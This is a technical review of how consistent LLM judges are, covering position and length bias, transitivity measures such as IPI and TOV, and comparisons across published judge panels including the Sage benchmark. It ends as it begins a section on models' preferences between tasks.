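The same judge, with the most extreme position bias possible, can look perfectly transitive, perfectly cyclic or like a coin toss.

If the evaluator doesn't use a tie threshold, the result in the last row depends on anything else that even slightly affects the judge's choices, because the averages are exactly 0.5. Random noise will make 25% of triples cycles, while a slight preference for better or longer answers will produce no cycles.

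Some real models come close to this rule. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a dataset in which 18 judges compared the answers of 45 models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B judged pairs of answers in both orders and picked whichever came first in more than 99% of its judgments.

An evaluator can also discard the pairs where the judge's choice flips when the answers swap positions, then look for cycles among the rest. Zarei and colleagues did this with their summary judges and found cycles in at most 1.7% of the remaining triples, and none for four of the eight combinations of judge and prompt layout. However, this filter had already removed most of the triples because of position bias. A pair is kept only if the judge picks the same answer in both orders, which is more likely when the answers clearly differ, so the low rate applies to the easier comparisons.

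### A judge that always picks the longer answer

A judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle. It also passes the standard check for position bias, because swapping the order of the answers doesn't change which one it picks.

The same is true of any judge that gives each answer a single number and picks the larger one. Chatterjee (2026), in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, equates transitivity with the existence of one global ranking that fits all the pairwise results. This definition does not specify what the ranking is based on. Reward models, which developers use to train chatbots, give each response a single score, so comparing their scores cannot produce a cycle. Yet they favour longer responses, as *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes.

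Combining length with quality doesn't cause cycles either, as long as the judge gives them the same weights in every comparison. Suppose answers A, B and C have qualities of 2, 1 and 0 and lengths of 0, 2 and 4 on some standard scale, and the judge adds the two numbers. Their totals are 2, 3 and 4, so the judge ranks C first and A last, in exactly the reverse order of quality, with perfect consistency. (A judge whose criteria shift from pair to pair can still cycle.)

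### Quality, position and length in one model

A single formula can combine the three influences:

log-odds of choosing A = α × (quality of A − quality of B) + β × position + γ × (length of A − length of B)

Position is +1 if A comes first and −1 if A comes second. The coefficient α is the judge's sensitivity to quality, β is its position bias and γ is its length bias. This is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model when α is one and β and γ are zero.

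Several groups use some version of this formula. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) adds a single shift for position. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) includes position, length and each judge's affinity for particular models. Liu and colleagues include position, length and whether an answer comes from the judge's own model family, and they fitted their model to 65,208 verdicts from four datasets. Adding the position term reduced the prediction error on unseen prompts (measured as log loss) by 14% to 23%, while adding only the length term reduced it by 1% or less. Length could still matter more than this suggests, because if a model always writes long answers and judges favor them, the fit gives that model a higher score and the length term captures only the remaining effect of length.

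The formula also shows why length and position affect transitivity differently. Quality and length are properties of the answer, so they can be added into one score per answer, αq + γl, and the judge compares these scores. A preference for a particular model family works the same way. An answer's position can change between comparisons, giving it a bonus in one pair and a penalty in another, so no fixed score can include it.

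### Low sensitivity or strong bias

In the formula, a judge such as GPT-3.5-Turbo could flip more often because α is low or because β is high. The table compares three judges on a pair of equally long answers, where A is better than B by 2.

| Judge | α | β | P(A) when A is first | P(A) when A is second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, mild position bias | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
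| Insensitive, mild position bias | 0.2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Sensitive, strong position bias | 1 | 5 | 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

The first judge prefers A in both orders. The second changes its choice when the order is swapped, even though its position bias is no larger than the first judge's. The quality difference contributes only 0.4 to its log-odds, too little to outweigh a position effect of 1. The third judge is as sensitive to quality as the first, but its choice also changes with the order because its position bias is five times as strong.

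A judge flips whenever the quality gap is smaller than β/α. That limit is 1 for the first judge and 5 for the other two. The flip rate therefore measures position bias relative to sensitivity, so a high rate could come from strong bias, low sensitivity, or both.

The same limit determines how often position causes cycles. Suppose the judge always gives the more probable label and sees each pair in one random order. A triple then produces a cycle 25% of the time if both neighbouring gaps (best to middle, and middle to worst) are below the limit, and never if either gap is above it. For answers with qualities of 4, 2 and 0, the first judge produces no cycles and the other two produce them 25% of the time. For qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0, all three judges produce them 25% of the time. A weaker judge can therefore be less transitive than a stronger one with the same position bias, because more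 triples have both gaps below its limit.

Both kinds of difference appear among real judges. In the estimates from Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B and the much larger Qwen3-Next-80B have the same position bias, and each would pick the first of two equally good answers about 68% of the time. But their sensitivities to quality are 0.235 and 0.713, so by the rule above, the smaller model would flip on quality gaps about three times as wide. Gemma-3n-E4B and Llama-4-Maverick differ mainly in position bias. Gemma would pick the first of two equally good answers 89% of the time and Maverick 58%. Their sensitivities are similar, at 0.610 and 0.681, though gemma's estimate is imprecise.

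### Position bias that looks like low sensitivity

If researchers estimate a judge's sensitivity without including position in the model, a strong position bias makes the judge look less sensitive than it is. Liu and colleagues calculated that when answers are close in quality, the estimated sensitivity is about 1 − D² times its true value, where D is the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the probability that it picks the second. A judge that picks the first answer 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so it appears only about 36% as sensitive as it is. Presenting each pair in both orders does not correct this error.

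They tested the prediction by estimating position bias on one set of prompts and sensitivity on another. For 15 judges, the observed shrinkage closely followed the predicted amount, with a correlation of 0.99 on a log scale. Llama-4-Scout, which tends to pick the second answer, had an estimated sensitivity of 0.36 without the position term and 0.67 with it. (Three other judges had estimates of zero, which left no usable ratio. By their estimated position bias, all three would pick the first of two equally good answers at least 95% of the time.)

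This weakens one argument from the original experiment. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo's extreme probabilities shift to 0.5 after averaging, and they take this as confirmation that the model fails to distinguish quality. But the third judge in the table above gives probabilities of 0.999 and 0.05, which average to 0.52, and its sensitivity is as high as the first judge's. A judge with no sensitivity to quality and a β of only 1 would give 0.73 and 0.27, which are much less extreme.

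GPT-3.5-Turbo's extreme probabilities could reflect general overconfidence rather than strong bias. The third judge is the second with both coefficients multiplied by five, so one could also describe it as an insensitive judge that is overconfident about everything. Token probabilities measure a model's confidence, which may not match its ability. It is therefore safer to compare α between judges using estimates based on how often their verdicts change, as in the data Liu and colleagues used, than estimates based on the probabilities of single calls.

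### What averaging both orders removes

*Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* states that averaging a judge's probabilities over both orders "eliminates positional bias". Averaging removes the advantage of either position, but the size of the averaged preferences still depends on how strong the bias was.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, analyzed a judge with a quality scale and a position bonus. They proved that its preference for A, averaged over both presentation orders, is above 0.5 exactly when A has the higher underlying score, however large the bonus is. Averaged preferences therefore never form a cycle, even if the bonus varies from pair to pair. They also proved that any position bonus brings the average closer to 0.5 than it would otherwise be.

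With a tie threshold, this pull towards 0.5 can create non-transitive patterns. The next table uses answers with qualities of 4, 2 and 0 and a sensitivity of 1. The two neighbouring pairs share a column because they have the same quality gap.

| β | Average for A over B, and for B over C | Average for A over C | Result under the tie threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.842 | 0.973 | Ranking A, B, C |
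| 5 | 0.523 | 0.634 | Two ties and a win: non-transitive |
| 7 | 0.503 | 0.524 | Three ties: transitive |

In every row, the judge's underlying preferences have the same perfect order, but its PNT goes from 0% to 100% and back to 0% as position bias increases. A judge with a moderately strong bias can therefore score worse than one with an overwhelming bias.

Low sensitivity can produce the same pattern. With α at 0.05 and β at 1, the averages are 0.520, 0.520 and 0.539, which again count as two ties and a win. But a high flip rate does not always lead to non-transitive patterns, even with the threshold. The insensitive judge from the earlier table, with α at 0.2 and β at 1, flips on all three pairs, but its averages of 0.58, 0.58 and 0.65 still give a perfect ranking.

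Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities avoids the problem. The first judge's log-odds are 3 when A comes first and 1 when A comes second. Their average, 2, is the contribution from quality, and half their difference, 1, is the position bias. The insensitive judge's log-odds of 1.4 and −0.6 give a quality contribution of 0.4 and a position bias of 1. Cai and colleagues use this relationship to define a judge's preference without position bias. The method requires usable probabilities in both orders, or enough repeated verdicts to estimate them, and it assumes that position bias shifts the log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions in the two orders.

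### A positive SNTD without a cycle

SNTD can be above zero for a judge whose only fault is a constant position bonus. For example, a judge with β = 1 might compare three equally good answers, with A shown before B, B before C, and A before C. It prefers the first answer in each pair with probability 0.73, so its verdicts form the ranking A, B, C.

These probabilities do not fit one Bradley-Terry scale. A and B each beat C with the same probability, which implies 0.50 for A over B. Predicting the other pairs the same way, each from the remaining two, gives 0.50 for B over C and 0.88 for A over C. The resulting SNTD is 0.036, where the largest possible divergence is 1. With β at 3, it is 0.145. If the evaluator first averages each pair over both orders, all three probabilities become 0.5 and SNTD is zero.

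The formula published by Xu and colleagues computes the divergence first and then averages over calls and orders. (Their formula for the predicted probability also lacks a minus sign, so as printed it gives B's chance of winning instead of A's.) If their code also averages last, SNTD still contains the position bias that averaging removes from the preferences behind PNT. A strong position bonus alone could then explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo has a high SNTD but few cycles, even if its preferences were perfectly ordered.

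Averaging first does not always bring SNTD to exactly zero. Cai and colleagues proved that with a position bonus, averaged probabilities generally don't fit a single Bradley-Terry scale for three answers of different quality. The deviation can be small, though. For answers of quality 4, 2 and 0 and a sensitivity of 1, SNTD after averaging is about 0.001 when β is 1 and 0.006 when β is 5.

### What a low cycle rate after swapping can show

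GPT-3.5-Turbo's averaged preferences are too transitive to be pure noise. A weak sensitivity to quality could explain this, and so could a fixed bias toward longer answers.

These possibilities cannot be distinguished from the verdicts alone when the better answers are also longer. Suppose each extra unit of quality comes with one extra unit of length. Then a judge with α = 0.2 and γ = 0 gives exactly the same probabilities as one with α = 0 and γ = 0.2, in every pair and in both orders.

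More generally, according to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), fitting a model to a judge's verdicts cannot separate quality from a bias that depends on the answers themselves. Any apparent correction comes from the analyst's prior assumptions. Position bias is the exception, because swapping the order changes the answers' positions but not their content.

Liu and colleagues give an example with two model families, each supplying one answer and one judge. If the answers are equally good and the judges are unbiased, both judges split evenly between the answers. They would also split evenly if the first answer were better by one unit, but the first family's judge marked its own family's answer down by one unit and the second family's judge marked its own family's answer up by one unit. A judge from a third family would tell the two cases apart, because neither answer comes from its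 own family.

The equivalent for length is a set of answers in which quality, measured by a standard independent of the judge, does not increase with length.

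## Studies that measure many judges on the same answers

Xu and colleagues tested three judges, all from OpenAI. Showing a trend requires testing more judges from more companies on the same answers. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 13 judges, from the small open model Llama-3.1-8B to Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro. Their test suite, Sage, needs no human labels because it scores only whether a judge's verdicts agree with one another.

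### How Sage works

Sage has 650 questions from RewardBench2 (a benchmark for judges with known better answers) and from a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Each question has six answers. On the easy tier, the answers come from six models of very different ability, from Gemini-2.5-Pro to the tiny Llama-3.2-1B. On the hard tier, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six, so they are much closer in quality. Human annotators needed 7.3 minutes per comparison on the easy tier and 10.4 on the hard one.

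The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts per question. It writes an explanation before each verdict and may declare a tie. Feng and colleagues then calculate two scores:

- Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the share of the 15 pairs on which the two orders disagree. It counts order flips, and also pairs with a tie in one order and a winner in the other.
- Weak total order violation (TOV) is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that must change before all of them fit one ranking with ties.

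A judge that always picks the first answer has an IPI of 1. Any strict ranking agrees with exactly half of the judge's verdicts, so its TOV is 15. Its PNT is zero, however, so PNT can hide position bias that counts as a failure in Sage.

### Thirteen judges on two tiers

The last column of the table is a calculation from the published averages, explained below.

| Judge | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, easy | TOV, hard | Hard TOV beyond 15 × IPI |
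|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.09 | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.087 | 0.269 | 1.33 | 4.35 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.098 | 0.331 | 1.49 | 5.18 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.115 | 0.396 | 1.76 | 6.36 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.126 | 0.388 | 1.92 | 6.08 | 0.26 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 0.133 | 0.415 | 2.09 | 6.57 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 2.16 | 6.70 | 0.16 |
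| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.157 | 0.467 | 2.38 | 7.45 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.162 | 0.413 | 2.45 | 6.44 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.160 | 0.460 | 2.49 | 7.76 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 0.502 | 2.50 | 7.87 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 3.41 | 8.87 | 0.27 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.279 | 0.464 | 4.43 | 7.69 | 0.73 |

The scores broadly fit the claim that stronger judges are more consistent. Gemini-2.5-Pro has the best scores on both tiers, and two small, older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude-3-Haiku, have the worst scores on the easy tier. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would have an IPI of 0.5. On the hard tier, GPT-4o-mini is at that level and Llama-3.1-8B is above it, which suggests that Llama-3.1-8B leans towards one position or often declares a tie in only one order.

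Random variation explains little of the inconsistency on the hard tier. Raising the temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens) from 0.1 to 0.9 left the IPI of Qwen3-4B between 0.378 and 0.379. Random variation could matter more on the easy tier. In a separate check of 800 comparisons, each repeated 20 times, Feng and colleagues estimated that a single verdict matches the most common one at least 97% of the time. If each verdict differs from the most common one 3% of the time, about 6% of pairs of verdicts will disagree by chance, which is not far below Gemini-2.5-Pro's 7.2%.

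All 13 judges did much worse on the hard tier. Feng and colleagues put the increase at about 200%. IPI rose by a factor of 3.5 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, 2.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.7 for Claude-3-Haiku. In the original AlpacaEval experiment, by contrast, GPT-3.5-Turbo's PNT stayed flat however close the answers were. Models weaker than those in the table also did worse on the hard tier. Mistral-7B's IPI rose from 0.399 on the easy tier to 0.765 on the hard one, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 0.429 to 0.815. So weak judges do detect something that differs more between six models than between six answers from one model. It could be quality, but different models also write at different lengths and in different styles.

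### How much of TOV is order inconsistency

If a judge gives conflicting verdicts on the two orders of a pair, no ranking can fit both, so at least one verdict has to change. TOV therefore cannot be lower than 15 × IPI. On the hard tier, that minimum is 3.75 out of a TOV of 4.08 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, leaving 0.33, and 8.60 out of 8.87 for Llama-3.1-8B, leaving 0.27. Across the 13 judges, order inconsistency alone accounts for at least 89% of TOV on the hard tier and 94% on the easy one.

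TOV is therefore nearly IPI on a different scale, so a judge's rank on TOV adds little separate evidence about cycles. The remainder is not clearly related to judge strength. It is largest for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude-3-Haiku and smallest for GPT-5-Chat, and the best and worst judges by TOV have nearly equal remainders.

This calculation cannot show that Llama-3.1-8B would be as transitive as Gemini-2.5-Pro without its order effects. A flipped pair can be made to fit a ranking in either direction by changing one verdict, so it can hide a contradiction that a stable pair would reveal. Llama-3.1-8B has only about six stable pairs per question, compared with 11 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, so its cycles have fewer chances to show. A judge that always picked the first answer would have no remainder. The remainder also mixes cycles with tie patterns, and rounding can shift it by almost 0.01, which matters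 on the easy tier, where Gemini-2.5-Pro's remainder is only 0.01. Settling this would require counting cycles among the stable pairs for each question.

### Consistency and accuracy

Feng and colleagues compared the easy-tier scores with each judge's error rate on a part of LLMBar that pairs a correct answer with a wrong one written to look appealing. The rank correlation was 0.80 for IPI and 0.79 for TOV. With RewardBench2 errors on 599 of Sage's own questions, it was 0.89 and 0.88. These error rates measure strength separately from Sage's consistency scores, but they reflect skill at judging rather than general capability. With only thirteen judges, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.94.

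Part of the relationship is automatic, because every order flip includes at least one wrong verdict. This matters less for RewardBench2, where the judge picks the best of four answers.

Since IPI accounts for most of TOV, these correlations mainly link accuracy to order consistency. An older study, *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), measured order consistency and transitivity separately. Ten models compared summaries for coherence, compared search results for relevance, and decided which of two events came first. Transitivity was the share of groups of five items without a cycle, and order consistency was the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders. The paper also reported how often each model agreed with human labels. The table gives rank correlations across the ten models, calculated from the paper's published results for direct verdicts.

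| Task | Transitivity and accuracy | Order consistency and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of summaries | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Relevance of search results | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Order of events | −0.14 | 0.47 |

On all three tasks, order consistency distinguished the more accurate models more clearly than transitivity did. On summaries, 95% of Mistral-7B's groups of five had no cycle, more than for any other model except Phi-3-medium, yet its verdict changed with the order for 40% of pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo was more accurate and more consistent across orders than Mistral-7B, but had the most cycles of the ten models. If the researchers always presented the pairs in list order, position bias may have made some of the weaker models look more transitive.

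When the models reasoned step by step, transitivity fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task and stayed the same in the other. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning lets the model apply different standards to different pairs. The correlation between transitivity and accuracy rose to 0.85 and 0.83 on the first two tasks but was only 0.16 on the third. The claim that stronger judges are more consistent therefore has moderate to strong support from two tasks, depending on the prompt, and almost none from the third.

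Feng and colleagues also had twenty graduate students judge answers to 50 questions. The students' IPI was 0.145 on the easy tier, about the same as GPT-5-Chat's, and 0.332 on the hard tier, about the same as Qwen3-235B's. Feng and colleagues conclude that human labels are not a reliable gold standard. However, they gave the two orders of each pair to different people so that nobody could remember an earlier verdict. The human score therefore includes disagreement between people, while each model is compared only with itself. On the hard tier, the human TOV of 6.52 is 1.54 above the minimum set by order inconsistency, a larger gap than for any of the 13 models. This could be because people with different tastes contributed verdicts to the same set, which can produce Condorcet's paradox.

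### Size within one model family

Comparing judges within one model family reduces the effect of differences in training. Wang and colleagues tested 11 judges from four families on questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. They ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie when the two results disagreed. They measured the share of groups of four answers in which at least one of the four triples is non-transitive, so their figure is higher than the share of individual triples that are non-transitive.

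They then tried another rule, which added the judge's probabilities for each outcome (a win, a loss or a tie) across the two orders and took the outcome with the highest total.

| Judge | Disagreements count as ties | Probabilities added over both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 14.0% | 6.3% |
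| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 2.8% |

Among the three Llama models, the larger ones fail less often under both rules. When disagreements count as ties, GPT-3.5-Turbo is only slightly worse than GPT-4o, a far smaller gap than Xu and colleagues found between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. Adding the probabilities removes more than half of the failures for every judge, but the weaker models still do worse, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's failure rate is more than twice GPT-4o's.

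When Xu and colleagues averaged over both orders and dropped the tie threshold, the difference between their two judges disappeared. Here, a clear difference remains after combining the orders, which is important for the strength claim. But the two tests are not equivalent, because the judges in the later study could still return a tie after the probabilities were combined. Some of the remaining failures may therefore be tie patterns. The judges also wrote an explanation first, with random sampling switched on, so noise may account for some of the difference.

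In other model families, the larger model is not always more consistent. Wang and colleagues report that the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2 was less inconsistent than the 27-billion version. A version of Llama-8B trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a failure rate of 44.6% when disagreements were counted as ties, more than double that of the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge. The failure rates of two models of the same size can therefore differ more than those of models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

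Sage has a similar exception. Qwen3-4B is more consistent than Qwen3-30B-A3B on both tiers, but the larger model activates only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters for each token. Consistency rises with the number of active parameters across Qwen3-30B-A3B (3.3 billion), Qwen3-4B (4 billion) and Qwen3-235B-A22B (22 billion), though three models are too few to show that this is the right measure. In the older Qwen2.5 family, the 7B model is more consistent than the 3B model on easy pairs (an IPI of 0.429 against 0.530) but less consistent on hard pairs (0.815 against 0.687).

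GPT-5-Chat fits less well with the claim that stronger judges are more consistent. The abstract of the Sage paper lists GPT-5 among the top performers, with inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. In the results, however, GPT-5-Chat ranks seventh of 13 on the easy tier and eighth on the hard tier, where its IPI is 0.436. Its IPI on hard questions also varies by category, from about 0.29 for mathematics and safety to 0.57 for following exact instructions and 0.58 for staying on topic.

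GPT-5-Chat came first on a different kind of consistency. Feng and colleagues asked each judge to score answers one at a time, then checked whether the higher-scored answer also won when the judge compared the two directly. On the easy tier, it won 78% of the time with GPT-5-Chat as the judge and 69% with Gemini-2.5-Pro. A judge can therefore rank among the best or in the middle of the same panel, depending on which verdicts the researchers compare.

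### Who wrote the answers and how the judge replies

The two most consistent judges in Sage are Gemini models. A Gemini model also wrote all the answers on the hard tier, and Gemini models wrote two of the six answers on the easy tier. If judges compare text from their own model family more reliably, part of Gemini's lead comes from the choice of answers rather than from strength.

To test whether the hard tier's difficulty depends on which model wrote its answers, Feng and colleagues had Qwen3-235B write a new set. They report results for one judge, whose IPI was 0.388 on the Gemini answers and 0.386 on the Qwen answers. These scores match Qwen3-4B's, so a small Qwen judge gained almost nothing from seeing answers by a Qwen model, which is mild evidence against a family advantage. The paper gives no results on the new set for Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash, so it is unclear whether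 they would keep their lead on another company's answers.

The ranking also depends on whether the judge explains its verdict. Without an explanation, most judges became less consistent on the easy tier, while on the hard tier some became less consistent and others more. On the hard tier, Qwen3-30B-A3B's IPI rose from 0.413 to 0.649, and the model dropped from sixth place by TOV to last. DeepSeek-V3's IPI fell from 0.467 to 0.349, and the model climbed from ninth to third. Feng and colleagues say that weaker models need the explanation while some top models do not, but GPT-4o-mini also improved without one, from 0.502 to 0.417. The Gemini models kept the top two places with or without explanations.

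### Making the same model more consistent

If consistency simply reflected capability, changing the instructions or training a model on judging would not make much difference. In Sage, both did.

Feng and colleagues had the judge write one set of criteria per question, then apply it to all the pairs of answers. On the hard tier, this lowered IPI by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. They take the improvement as evidence of "situational preference", in which the judge uses different criteria for different pairs. That could cause cycles, but the larger improvement was in agreement between the two orders of a pair, which contain the same two answers. If both percentages describe the same judges, the contradictions beyond order inconsistency must have increased slightly, perhaps because fewer flipped pairs were left to absorb them. The experiment shows that fixed criteria make verdicts less sensitive to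 order, but not that changing criteria had been causing cycles.

Training a model to judge had larger effects. The study tested six specialised judges and the general models they were built on. Five were more consistent than their base models on the hard tier, with IPI 21% to 35% lower. The sixth, JudgeLRM-3B, was 10% worse. On the easy tier, Skywork-Critic, a specialised version of Llama-3.1-8B, had an IPI of 0.125, compared with 0.221 for its base model and 0.143 for GPT-5-Chat. Training on preference data does not make an 8-billion-parameter model more capable than GPT-5-Chat in general, so consistency at judging is at least partly separate from general capability.

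Combining judges helped less. A panel of three strong models lowered TOV by 6% on the easy tier and 4% on the hard one compared with its best member. A panel of weaker models lowered it by 15% and 2%. Having copies of one model debate before the verdict usually made judgments less consistent. On hard pairs, debate lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's IPI to 0.518, from 0.649 with a direct verdict, but having the model explain its verdict lowered it further, to 0.413. Feng and colleagues also found that the open model gpt-oss-120b became somewhat more consistent as they raised its reasoning effort from low to high.

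In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to be more transitive. They report 67.96% non-transitivity for Qwen2.5-Max, a large commercial model. This is the share of answers that belong to a cyclic group, not the share of non-transitive triples, so it isn't directly comparable with the much lower rates above. An answer belongs to a cyclic group if a chain of preferences or ties leads from it to other answers and back again.

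A single inconsistent preference can raise this measure to 100%. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers consistently, except that it prefers the last to the first. Of the 21 pairs, 20 fit the ranking, and five of the 35 triples (14%) are cycles, but every answer lies on a loop, so the measure is 100%. Ties can have the same effect. Yu and colleagues record a tie whenever the judge's verdicts differ between the two orders. If each answer ties with the next one down, all seven belong to one group, even though the judge never prefers a lower answer to a higher one.

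The figures can still be compared within the study, where lower is better. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.5%, worse than Qwen2.5-Max, as expected if stronger judges are more consistent. But Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.3%, close to the much larger Qwen2.5-Max. Auto-J, a specialised 13-billion-parameter judge built on the older Llama 2, did better than both, at 56.6%.

In the training experiment, Yu and colleagues collected verdicts from Qwen2.5-Max and discarded the roughly 20% that contradicted a ranking made by counting wins within each cyclic group. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 64.3% non-transitivity when trained on all the verdicts and 50.5% when trained on the remaining ones. Discarding a random 20% had little effect. Removing the contradictory verdicts raised agreement with human votes only from 66.5% to 67.1%. The resulting model was much more transitive than Qwen2.5-Max, but Qwen2.5-Max still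 agreed with human votes more often, at 68.9%.

### Panels that count only cycles

Two newer studies avoid ties by making the judge choose. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cycles, depending on the judge and criterion. But between 33% and 67% of the articles had at least one cycle, and Gupta and Kumar argue that inconsistency is widespread despite the low averages.

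Chance would produce a high share of articles with a cycle, because eight summaries form 56 triples. If each triple independently has a probability p of being a cycle, the chance of at least one cycle is 1 − (1 − p)^56. The table applies this formula to the coherence results.

| Judge | Triples that are cycles | Articles with a cycle, expected | Articles with a cycle, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
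| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 71% | 50% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | 90% | 50% |

Fewer articles had cycles than the formula predicts, so the cycles cluster. Some clustering is inevitable, because one odd verdict can create several cycles. If a judge ranks eight summaries perfectly but prefers the last to the first, that verdict creates six cycles. For Mistral-Small, about a quarter of the cycles on coherence came from one article, where 17 of the 56 triples were cycles. Random verdicts would produce 14 on average, so the judge may have been guessing on that article.

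Mistral-Small, the smallest of the three models with a published size, had the highest cycle rate on all four criteria, although on fluency it was only slightly above Llama-3.1-70B (3.4% against 3.3%). On coherence, its ranking of the eight summarising systems had almost no correlation with the human ranking (0.07), while the other three judges' correlations were between 0.57 and 0.71. Among those three, Llama-3.1-70B had the fewest cycles but the lowest correlation. Gupta and Kumar's conclusion that the criterion matters more than the judge holds for their separate test of numerical scores, but average cycle rates varied more across judges (1.6% to 3.5%) than across criteria (2.1% to 2.9%).

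Three repeats of every pair account for all 40,320 calls, so their experiment did not swap the order of the two answers. If they presented each pair in list order, position bias could have hidden some cycles here too.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three judges on long answers to questions, mostly from Reddit and Stack Exchange. GPT-4o produced cycles in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4-Scout in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 15.3%. All three agreed with human preferences between 68% and 69% of the time despite the threefold difference in cycles, which counts against using one measure as a stand-in for the other.

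These rates probably look higher than they would in other studies. Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as testable only if the first two verdicts form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. If they also left untestable triples out of the total, as the term suggests, a judge choosing at random would have a rate of 50% instead of 25%. This is because every cycle contains such a chain, but a properly ranked triple has one only when B is the middle answer, which happens a third of the time. Correcting for this gives about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples, in the same range as the rates for summaries. The paper describes no order swap for this test. It also doesn't give the number of triples, so it is unclear how much of the difference between judges is due to chance.

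### Comparing the panels

| Study | Judges | Ties | Order control | Measure | Does consistency follow strength? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 13, plus six specialised judges | Judge may declare them | Both orders, scored separately | IPI and TOV | Broadly, but GPT-5-Chat is mid-table |
| Wang and colleagues | 11 | Declared ties and order disagreements | Both orders | Groups of four with a non-transitive triple | Yes for Llama, no for Gemma |
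| Yu and colleagues | Four, plus newly trained ones | Order disagreements | Both orders | Answers in a cyclic group | Yes for Qwen, but a small specialised judge does best of the four |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four | None | No swap | Triples that are cycles | The least accurate judge has the most cycles; no clear order among the rest |
| Jahan and colleagues | Three | None | No swap described | Testable triples that are cycles | Unclear, since accuracy is nearly equal |
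| Liu and colleagues (2024) | Ten | None | Order consistency measured separately | Groups of five without a cycle | Moderately to strongly on two tasks, hardly on the third |

A judge's rank varies from one panel to another. Gemini-2.5-Flash is the second most consistent of 13 judges in Sage but has the most cycles of the three judges tested on long answers. GPT-4o-mini did better than GPT-4-Turbo in the AlpacaEval experiment and had the second-lowest average cycle rate on summaries, but it is second to last on Sage's hard tier. Some of this variation comes from which other judges were tested and some from the task. When Wang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B to judge factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately, on a smaller set of questions with different answers, its failure rate for groups of four averaged 44.7%, compared with 7.2% for overall quality. That difference is larger than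 the one between the 3-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models in the main test.

The newest judges in these panels, GPT-5-Chat and DeepSeek-V3.1, date from August 2025, so the results do not cover any model released in 2026.

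## Capability and cycles in models' choices between tasks and outcomes

The judge panels include no models newer than August 2025, and most of them measure strength by model size or skill at judging. Studies of models' own preferences cover newer models and use general capability benchmarks. Researchers ask a model which of two questions it would rather answer, or which of two events it would rather see happen, and count cycles as they would for a judge. The drawback is that there is no outside standard for ranking these items by quality. A model may be undecided between receiving a kayak and receiving a horse, but neither choice would be a mistake.

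### Twenty models choosing their own work

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of this kind. (A different Wang and colleagues wrote *TrustJudge*.) Wang, Lobanova and colleagues tested 20 models from ten companies, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite benchmark score that ranges from 12 to 57 across these models.

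In one experiment, each model chose between two questions and then had to answer the one it chose. The researchers took 180 questions from Quora and added 20 based on what models write about when they can choose freely. They sorted these into 20 groups of ten, with one question from each of ten categories, such as troubleshooting or relationship advice. Each model compared every pair within a group, for a total of 900 choices and 2,400 triples. A second experiment did the same with 180 work tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, in groups of nine.

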